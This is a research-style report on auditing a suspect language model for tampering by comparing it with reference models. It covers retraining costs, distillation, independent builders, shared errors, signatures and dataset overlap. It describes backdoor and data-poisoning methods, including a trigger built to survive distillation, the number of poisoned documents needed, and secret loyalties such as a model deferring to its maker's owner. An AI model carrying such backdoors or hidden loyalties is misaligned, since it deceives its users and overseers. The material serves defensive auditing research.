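An NVIDIA H100 chip can in theory perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used in training. *Olmo 3* reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model used about 41 per cent of the chips' capacity, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At that speed, that training run takes 800,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour each). A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 400 times larger, takes about 347 million GPU-hours, or 145 days on 100,000 chips.

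The price of a GPU-hour has risen above the $2 that *Olmo 3* assumes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its price for rental without a long contract to $4.50 from 1 October.

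| Price per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (*Olmo 3*'s assumption) | $1.6 million | $690 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $1.9 million | $820 million |
| $2.74 (transaction index, October 2026) | $2.2 million | $950 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $3.6 million | $1.6 billion |

An auditor may also struggle to find the chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the suppliers it asked had sold out.

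Real runs take more GPU-hours than the formula gives. For the 5.5 trillion tokens of *Olmo 3*'s main pretraining stage, the formula's estimate is about 730,000 GPU-hours. The developers used 980,000, including restarts after crashes, running 512 GPUs for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 for 35 days. The whole project, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, occupied 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. That would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $3.8 million at $2.74.

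*Apertus* (2025) reports a similar result for a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula predicts about 4.4 million GPU-hours. The main run used around 6 million on a related NVIDIA chip, not counting failures and downtime. The developers think a repeat could realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours with all overheads. It would therefore be sensible to budget for 1.3 to 2 times the formula's answer. If the same range applies to the larger run, it would cost about $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

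These figures leave out staff, data collection and most failed experiments. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from large amounts of text that it must first generate. Olmo 3's developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

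Repeating a finished training recipe saves an auditor the cost of developing one. But she needs the full recipe, so only the developer could retrain most commercial models. No developer appears to have published a retraining done to check whether a reference model had been tampered with. Zhu and colleagues trained their two OLMo models similarly, but only to test their method for finding common ancestors of models.

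### Repeating only the post-training

Repeating only the post-training on an older base model takes less compute than retraining from scratch. If the developer saved or published that base before the suspected attack, comparison with the new model can reveal later weight edits, fine-tuning on undeclared data, and poisoned web pages that appeared after the developer collected the older model's data. The new model will share any tampering in the older base or in the post-training data and code.

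Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on Olmo 3, and the developers spent much of that time comparing settings. A single fine-tuning run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which would cost about $25,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning would add to that cost, but an auditor who knows the final settings can skip the search for them.

Repeating post-training will not reliably remove poison from a base model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that an attacker adds to public online discussions to make models prefer one name over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference for the attacker's choice rose from 55 to 74 per cent when poison made up 0.1 per cent of training tokens. Fine-tuning removed about 60 per cent of the effect in that model and more than 85 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion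 parameters, but some of the effect remained at every size.

Some evidence suggests that backdoors are more persistent. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data could plant behaviours that survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

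### A smaller model on the same data

A small model trained from fresh starting weights on the same data is another reference that takes little compute to train. It can't have inherited an edit to the large model's weights or a backdoor from one of its ancestors. If the data contains poison, though, both models may learn it, and comparing them won't reveal it. To look for poison in the data, the auditor has to examine the small model itself, by scanning it for triggers or comparing it with another small model trained on different data.

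Retraining at a smaller scale only works if the small model learns what the large one would, and the evidence for this is mixed. Souly and colleagues' paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), is encouraging because nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had seen 20 times as much clean data. The propaganda study also found a roughly stable effect across sizes before fine-tuning. A small model might therefore show the poison, and the auditor should test it before fine-tuning weakens the effect.

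Other results suggest that a small model can fail to reveal poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier*, models with 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret responses more strongly than smaller ones. The study of dialect bias cites work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed. Sumit and colleagues found that their smallest student model failed to learn a backdoor that two larger ones learned, though they warn that the models differed in more than size. A small model may also be unable to carry out a complicated plan that a more capable model would learn from the same data. So finding a backdoor in the small model is a good reason to distrust the data, but failing to find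 one is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

The amount of training data matters even when the auditor retrains a small model. Developers usually train small models on less text, and a smaller random sample contains fewer poisoned documents. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters was trained on 6 trillion tokens that included 250 poisoned documents. If the auditor trains a model with 1 billion parameters and cuts the data in proportion, her sample will contain only about eight of them. The small model could then fail to learn a backdoor that the large one learned easily.

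She therefore has to train the small model on all the data, or at least on all the data she distrusts. *LinMix* reports that training a model of this size on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 6 trillion tokens would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost $120,000, about a twentieth of the price the formula gives for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on a smaller dataset can cost very little. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model in the 2-billion-parameter class that took 22,500 GPU-hours to train on consumer graphics cards, with a budget of $5,090.

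### Leaving out one source at a time

If small models take little enough compute to train, the auditor can train several, each without one of the data sources. Suppose the dataset has 24 sources, as in some of *LinMix*'s experiments, and every model misbehaves except the one trained without a particular code repository. She would then have good reason to suspect that repository. The method can expose poison in a single source, but not malicious code used in every run.

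This takes a lot of compute for large datasets. Training 24 models of 1 billion parameters, each on 23 of the 24 sources, would take about a million GPU-hours if the sources were of equal size and contained 6 trillion tokens in all. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about as many GPU-hours.

If the auditor already knows what misbehaviour to look for and believes that only one source is poisoned, she needs five runs. She numbers the sources from 1 to 24 and writes each number with five binary digits. The first run uses every source with a 1 in the first place, the second every source with a 1 in the second place, and so on. Source 13 is 01101, so if it is the poisoned one, the misbehaviour appears only in runs two, three and five. Each run uses about half the data, so the five together take two or three times as much computation as one run on everything.

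An attacker can defeat both schemes by poisoning more than one source. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and he puts 300 in each of two sources, every model that leaves out only one source is still trained on at least 300. In the five-run scheme, the two poisoned sources together can produce the same pattern that a third, clean source would produce if it were poisoned.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids some of the retraining. It trains separate parts of a model on separate datasets, and the user can switch off the part that learned from a particular dataset. An auditor could compare the model's behaviour with and without that part. But all the parts work with a common public model, and switching one off doesn't remove the effects of any poisoned data that the common model was trained on.

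### A student trained on trigger-free prompts

Forethought suggests making a reference from the suspect model. An auditor would distil it into a smaller student model, using prompts without the trigger, then check whether the two models differ more when the trigger appears. The note offers this as a research idea and reports no test of it.

The student should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger that it never saw. It also picks up many of the suspect's innocent habits, which then cancel out in the comparison. The auditor can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

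KL = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*) / *R*(*x*)],

where *P* and *R* are the probabilities that the suspect and the student give to each possible next token *x*. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two tokens. On an ordinary prompt, the suspect gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the student gives them 0.5 each, so the divergence is 0.02. With the trigger present, the suspect gives the attacker's token 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. The divergence jumps to 5.9.

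Whether this would work depends on whether backdoors survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They distilled these into clean models using a public set of ordinary instructions.

| Trigger | Teacher gives harmful answer | Student gives harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% |
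| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end of the request | 93.3% | 2.0% |

Without a trigger, the students gave harmful answers to 1.3 to 4.3 per cent of the same requests, so very little of the backdoors had passed to them. Sumit and colleagues similarly found that when none of the prompts contained "tq", their students refused it no more often than other strings.

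De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor that survives distillation. The attacker guesses which public datasets people will use for distillation and makes a trigger from several words that are common in them but rarely appear together. The teacher behaves well unless all the words are present, but each word on its own slightly raises the probability the teacher gives to harmful answers. The student learns these small shifts from thousands of harmless prompts. The full trigger worked on students up to about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 to 20 per cent for students of a clean teacher. It often worked even when the attacker had guessed the wrong dataset. An auditor could make the guess harder by writing her own prompts, but she can hardly avoid common words.

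She also can't be sure her prompts don't contain a trigger she doesn't know about. A few accidental triggers may do no harm. When 60 of the 3,000 prompts ended in "tq", Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students barely learned to distinguish it from other strings, but with 150 they refused prompts containing it 95 per cent of the time. A whole-sentence trigger began to pass to the students at 60 prompts. If the trigger is a topic, such as a particular politician, ordinary prompts may contain it far more often.

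An inherited backdoor can also be easy to miss. The Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of a request often responded to it in the middle too. Their students refused 85 to 88 per cent of requests with "tq" at the end but only 10 to 14 per cent with it in the middle. An auditor who tested "tq" only in the middle would have thought these students nearly clean. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing several positions and training another student on the same prompts without the teacher, to see what a student learns from the data alone.

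Distillation does not help against a loyalty that is active all the time, because the student would copy it along with everything else. Forethought also counts such loyalties among the most worrying attacks. Sumit and colleagues' students were also much less capable than their teachers, getting 37 to 46 per cent of the answers right on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for the teachers. Many differences between a student and its teacher would therefore be unrelated to tampering.

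In both sets of experiments, the students started as existing models, usually from the same company as the teacher. If someone had poisoned that company's pretraining data, teacher and student could share the backdoor before distillation began. A student that started from random weights would avoid this, but it would have to learn language from the teacher, which would take far more than 3,000 prompts.

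## Having a separate team or organisation build the reference

If the people who trained the old reference also retrain it, anyone who tampered with it once can do so again. The auditor can reduce this risk by getting the reference from somebody else. She could ask the company to have a second team train it, give the company's recipe to an outside body, or use a model another organisation has already made.

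| Who builds the reference | Who can no longer tamper with it | Who still can | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second team in the same company | The first team's engineers, and anyone using their stolen passwords | Executives, system administrators, suppliers of data and software | A second training run and slower work |
| Outside body with the company's recipe | Also the company's executives and administrators | Whoever wrote the recipe or prepared the data, and suppliers to both organisations | A second training run, delay, disclosure of trade secrets |
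| Another organisation, with a model it already has | Also the authors of the recipe | Common suppliers, people who publish poisoned web pages, states with agents in both organisations | Often little money, but a weaker or less similar model |

### What the auditor gains and gives up

A second team protects best against a single dishonest engineer. For this to work, nobody should be able to change both teams' data, code or machines. The second team should also start from the raw data, because if it uses the first team's finished dataset, it will copy any poison in that dataset.

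Executives are harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive in charge of both teams could tamper with both models. Separation also slows work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams, but warn that this may make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system. Those people would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service.

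Having an outside body build the reference keeps the company's executives out of the training run, but that body still follows the company's recipe. If an insider has put a malicious step in the recipe, the outside body may carry it out.

Disclosing the recipe also creates a security risk. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who knows how the filters work can write poisoned data that gets past them. Every outside body that receives the recipe is another place where an attacker could learn this. There will also be a delay, because an outside body would have to find chips and staff before it could start training.

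Using an existing model as the reference requires no new training run. The auditor can download a published model or pay to query a commercial one, but cannot control how its developer made it. If it is much weaker than the suspect, many differences between them will have nothing to do with tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this problem will get worse because one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others, leaving no comparable model to check its models against.

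### Programs written apart that failed together

Using separate builders helps only if they tend to fail independently. Software engineers once relied on the same assumption in N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978. Several teams write the same program, and a vote decides between their outputs. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

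Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They produced 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, carefully checked program.

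Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, which is roughly ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs were much more alike than this average suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed. By chance alone, the two would probably not have failed even one test in common.

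The students had made similar mistakes independently. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Working at different universities didn't prevent these shared faults, since every one in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

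The experiment covered one small problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Most of the students had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it.

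Knight and Leveson also found a weakness in two earlier experiments. The researchers had assumed that an output was correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they could have missed any error that both versions made. An auditor who trusts a suspect model because it agrees with the reference is making the same assumption.

A fault in a shared specification can also end up in every version. Knight and Leveson describe a study in which programmers used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person had written all three. In another study, researchers prepared two specifications independently and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote the programs. An outside body that receives only one recipe has no second specification to compare it with.

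### Why independent work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers can work independently and still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input *x*. If we choose two of these programs independently and give them the same random input, the chance that both fail is

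P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. The square of the average is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is never negative, so it can only raise the chance of a joint failure. It is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 90 per cent of inputs are easy, with 1 per cent of programs failing on each, and the other 10 per cent are hard, with 41 per cent failing on each. The average program then fails on 5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25 per cent of inputs. The variance in failure rate across inputs adds 1.44 percentage points, so two programs fail together on 1.69 per cent of inputs, nearly seven times the independent figure.

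Taking a majority vote among several programs can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a randomly chosen program has a 60 per cent chance of failing, but a majority of three has about a 65 per cent chance. An auditor with several references should therefore not decide by majority vote. She can instead follow the example of the Swedish railways, mentioned by Knight and Leveson, whose signalling software turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. If one clean reference differs from the suspect, that is enough reason to investigate, even if two others agree with the suspect.

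Testing can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of 200 acceptance tests so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. If developers instead screen their models with the same published scanner, the backdoors that remain will mostly be ones it misses.

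Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and find clear evidence that diverse versions still give some gain in reliability over a single version. Researchers disagree about how large the gain is, because it depends on how strongly the versions' failures are linked, which is hard to measure.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

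How often two models make the same mistakes is only indirect evidence about tampering. Models can make the same mistake without any tampering, because the question is hard or because they learned from the same misleading text. An attacker could also plant the same loyalty in two models that make quite different mistakes. Still, a high rate of shared errors suggests that the models learned from similar data or by similar methods, and some kinds of tampering could reach both models in the same way.

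### Could one attacker reach several companies?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that secret loyalties need technical defences because attackers design them to escape the public scrutiny that can restrain open ones. Bowers and colleagues' poisoned classifiers suggest that someone with access to a company's training systems could also corrupt the monitor meant to catch a disloyal model. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. The same reasoning supports getting a reference model from a different source than the model it is used to check.

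*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a further reason. It treats secret loyalties as uncorrelated across companies, because a loyalty to a particular person normally exists only if somebody planted it, and one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company. Goals that emerge by accident in training, it says, could appear in every company's models if they are hard enough to prevent. The essay suggests giving models from different companies the same work and having them check one another's answers.

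Having a separate organisation build the reference is most convincing when the attacker is an executive, because an executive usually controls only one company. It may also help with a loyalty that nobody planted. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests that training can make a model loyal to its own makers, and that this may be partly what happened when Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. A second team at the same company might reproduce such a habit, but another company's model would probably not defer to the same person.

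The argument is weaker for states. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* itself expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research. A state with agents in two companies could plant the same loyalty in both companies' models. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* says that someone who has planted a loyalty in one model has likely planted similar ones in others. An attacker who knew which model the auditor uses as a reference would have an extra motive to tamper with it, because doing so would hide the tampering in the suspect model.

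To tamper with both the model and the reference, an attacker would have to break in twice. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is discovered is 36 per cent. Each attempt could leave traces in logs, data or code. A careful attacker might decide that a second attempt isn't worth the risk, especially if its discovery would also expose the first.

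The auditor can start by listing likely attackers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 people to whom a loyalty would be most worrying, mainly senior officials and executives, or 500 to 2,000 if technical insiders are included. She can then ask whether each of the 25 could reach both the suspect model's developer and the reference's. A reference from another American company may be good enough if she is worried about a rival executive. If she is worried about a state with agents throughout the American industry, she might do better with a weaker model from another country, as long as that country is not the state in question.

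### How much a second or third reference helps

Suppose the suspect is tampered with. The auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the same compromise reached every available reference, for example through a software library that all developers use. If it did not, each reference has a separate 5 per cent chance of sharing the tampering. With *n* references, the chance that they all share it is

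0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

The last column of the table shows what happens if she can halve the common risk to 0.5 per cent.

| Number of references | All share the tampering, 1% common risk | All share the tampering, 0.5% common risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.48% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.51% |

Adding a second reference reduces the chance a lot, but adding a third reduces it very little, because no number of references can bring it below the common risk. Once there are two references, halving the common risk helps more than adding a third. It may also be cheaper if the third reference would require another full training run.

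This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula in another form. *θ* is the chance that a reference shares the tampering, which is 1 if the common compromise has happened and 0.05 if it has not. The average of *θ* is 5.95 per cent. The square of that average (0.35 per cent) plus the variance of *θ* (0.89 per cent) gives 1.25 per cent, the figure in the table for two references.

More references can't make up for poorly chosen prompts either. Suppose the auditor starts by putting the chance that the suspect has been tampered with at 10 per cent, and her comparison catches 90 per cent of tampering that a reference doesn't share. If she uses the same prompts with every reference, she will miss the same 10 per cent each time. When she finds no difference, the chance that the suspect has been tampered with falls to 1.7 per cent with one reference and to 1.2 per cent with two or three.

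Every extra reference can also cause a false alarm. If each of three references has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing tampering of its own, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one does. If only one does, comparing it with the other two can help identify it, but someone still has to investigate it.

### What today's developers have in common

Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers deliberately make their backup systems different, by looking for causes that could disable all of them at once and changing the designs to remove those causes. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. An auditor choosing a reference can similarly look for a developer that differs from the suspect model's developer in the places where she most fears tampering.

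Many developers write their training programs with PyTorch, an open-source library, and run them on NVIDIA chips with NVIDIA's software. Two companies may also rent those chips from the same cloud provider. A malicious change in the library could then affect both training runs, and so could a dishonest administrator at the provider. Training the reference with another library on another maker's chips would remove these common causes, though moving the code could introduce new faults.

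Data contractors are easier to overlook. Developers pay outside firms to write and rate examples for post-training, and one firm may supply several developers. An employee of that firm could slip the same poisoned examples into each delivery without access to any developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne give Scale AI as an example of an outside supplier and want developers to scrutinise such data more closely. They suggest that suppliers keep auditable records of who has handled the data, but say that methods for proving its integrity still need research.

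AI coding assistants are becoming a common cause as well. Banerjee and Aarne reported that AI wrote 25 to 30 per cent of new code at major technology companies, but this figure is now out of date. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. His figure is self-reported and covers only his own work. It doesn't show how much of the code was for training models, or how carefully people reviewed it. Banerjee and Aarne think it plausible that AI will soon write 95 per cent of new code.

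If two developers use the same coding assistant, an attacker who corrupts it could alter both of their training programs. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives poison a popular coding assistant so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and companies have to rewrite years of work. An auditor in that position would want a reference model that finished training before the assistant existed. Such a model would be old and probably much weaker than the suspect, but the assistant could not have altered its training code.

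Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made programs so much cheaper to write. The same may happen with training code. A company could have an assistant write a second training program from a plain description, which would cost little compared with the training run. But if the same assistant wrote the first program, the second version would not remove the most obvious common cause. The company would do better to use an assistant from a different developer or have people write the most sensitive parts.

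### Checking a downloaded reference

An auditor who uses another organisation's published model also has to know that she has received the right file. The simplest check is to compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, her file is almost certainly identical to the one the developer hashed. But if the file and the published hash come from the same website, an intruder who controls the site can replace both.

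A digital signature is harder to fake. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the download site can't sign an altered model unless they also have the secret key. The auditor needs to get the public key from somewhere other than that site, or the intruder could replace the key too.

Neither check shows that the model is clean. A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's key signed this file. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or an insider altered the weights before the company signed them, the signature will still be valid.

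Banerjee and Aarne regard hashes and signed checkpoints as the most promising defence against an attacker who swaps a finished model for a poisoned one. They want developers to verify a model's origin at each stage of development, and to have more than one person approve a release. After release, the developer should regularly check that the model it is running still matches the approved hash. This is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

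The auditor should check everything she downloads, including any code that defines the model's design, since Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that such code can contain a backdoor. She should also be careful with converted copies. Volunteers often publish smaller versions of a model that store each weight with fewer digits. These files have different hashes from the original, so the developer's signature does not cover them. If she needs a smaller version, she can download the signed original and convert it herself.

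An auditor can also save a model's hash and, if someone later breaks into the site that hosts the model, compare it with the hash of a fresh download to see whether the file has changed.

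## Training the reference on data from different sources

Two organisations that share no staff, code or weights can still train their models on the same poisoned web pages. If the auditor fears poisoned data, she needs a reference trained on text from different sources. Such references are hard to find, because most large datasets draw on the same few sources.

### Where the text comes from

Seven of the largest and most popular open web datasets for training language models all came from one archive, Common Crawl, according to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024). Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2007. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, and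 all the documents in two other popular datasets, FineWeb and DCLM.

Developers also build new datasets out of existing ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. It also describes someone else's dataset, which combines a selection from FineWeb with DCLM, part of Dolma and a fourth collection. Two models whose documentation names different datasets may therefore have been trained on many of the same pages.

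Each team extracts, filters and deduplicates the pages in its own way, and the fingerprint study found that a passage's style is a fairly reliable clue to which of the seven datasets it came from. But the datasets aren't independent, because tampered text in the pages they share can end up in more than one of them.

Wikipedia and public code repositories are much smaller sources, but most developers use them. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Anyone can edit it, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of its text.

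### Measuring the overlap

An auditor who has both datasets can measure their overlap, most quickly by comparing web addresses. *FinGPT* (2023) did this for two Finnish datasets from Common Crawl, mC4-Fi and CC-Fi. Of the addresses in mC4-Fi, 65 per cent were also in CC-Fi, but only 29 per cent of the addresses in CC-Fi were in mC4-Fi. The auditor needs the share of the suspect model's training pages that also went into the reference. That would be 65 per cent if the suspect was trained on mC4-Fi and the reference on CC-Fi, and 29 per cent if the datasets were swapped.

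Matching addresses can miss copies of a text on other websites, so researchers also compare the texts themselves. With a billion pages in each dataset, there are 10¹⁸ pairs, far too many to check one by one. A method called MinHash avoids this. It cuts each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and treats the page as a set of runs. The similarity of pages *A* and *B* is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

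the number of runs that occur in both pages divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function then gives every run a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is exactly *J*.

The program repeats this with, for example, 112 hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and compares two pages only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

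1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴,

which is 92 per cent for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and 5 per cent for pages with a similarity of 0.5.

This can badly undercount overlap. *FinGPT* also compared the text of 100,000 pages that were in both Finnish datasets. On average, 73 per cent of the five-word runs in the mC4-Fi version were in the CC-Fi version, and 84 per cent the other way round. That gives a similarity of about 0.64 and, by the formula, a 33 per cent chance of a match, so the program with these settings would overlook about two-thirds of such pairs, although each pair is the same web page processed by two teams. Exact matching is stricter still. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found no exact duplicates in C4, another Common Crawl dataset, but it did find large clusters of pages generated from the same template.

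Measured overlap can be low when a dataset contains unusual material. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages and PDF files. Near-duplicate hashing found a possible match in other German datasets for only 5 per cent of the web pages and 9 per cent of the PDFs. The same work also gives a pooled figure of 88 per cent of documents without a match, which implies slightly more overlap. The researchers present these rates as a rough screen because the method can miss real duplicates and suggest false ones.

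### How many poisoned documents are enough

Whether an overlap matters depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model. The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They trained the largest models on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

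Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each finished model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is higher when text is less predictable. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the output was visibly gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

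The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned another to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

All of these are simple behaviours with a fixed trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Training on clean text after the poisoned text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

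In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a different result with another attack. They fine-tuned a model on innocent-looking answers that made it favour Catholicism without any trigger. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, because the poisoned share was 40 per cent in both mixtures.

A reader commenting on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by the same researchers, suggests why the results differ. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it doesn't make the model unlearn the response. But if the attacker wants to change the model's general attitude, every clean example counteracts that change.

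This suggests counting the poison as a share of the documents relevant to the behaviour. If 250 poisoned documents contain a trigger that occurs nowhere else, they are 100 per cent of the documents with that trigger, however large the dataset is. If the same 250 documents praise a software supplier that 100,000 other documents discuss, they are about 0.25 per cent of the documents about that supplier. The failure with 100 documents shows that a trigger also needs some minimum number of poisoned documents.

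Two other results fit this explanation, though neither experiment was designed to test it. The propaganda study used a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent and found a stable effect across model sizes, although the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data for their conditional loyalty by increasing the clean data fourfold while keeping the model's exposure to poisoned examples at about 48,000. The dilution made no difference beyond the margin of error.

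An auditor who trains her own reference can't rely on clean text to dilute poisoned documents. Adding ten times as much clean text would probably weaken a general bias towards the supplier, but it would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. To prevent such a backdoor, she has to keep the poisoned documents out, for example by excluding the source she distrusts.

### From overlap to a poisoned reference

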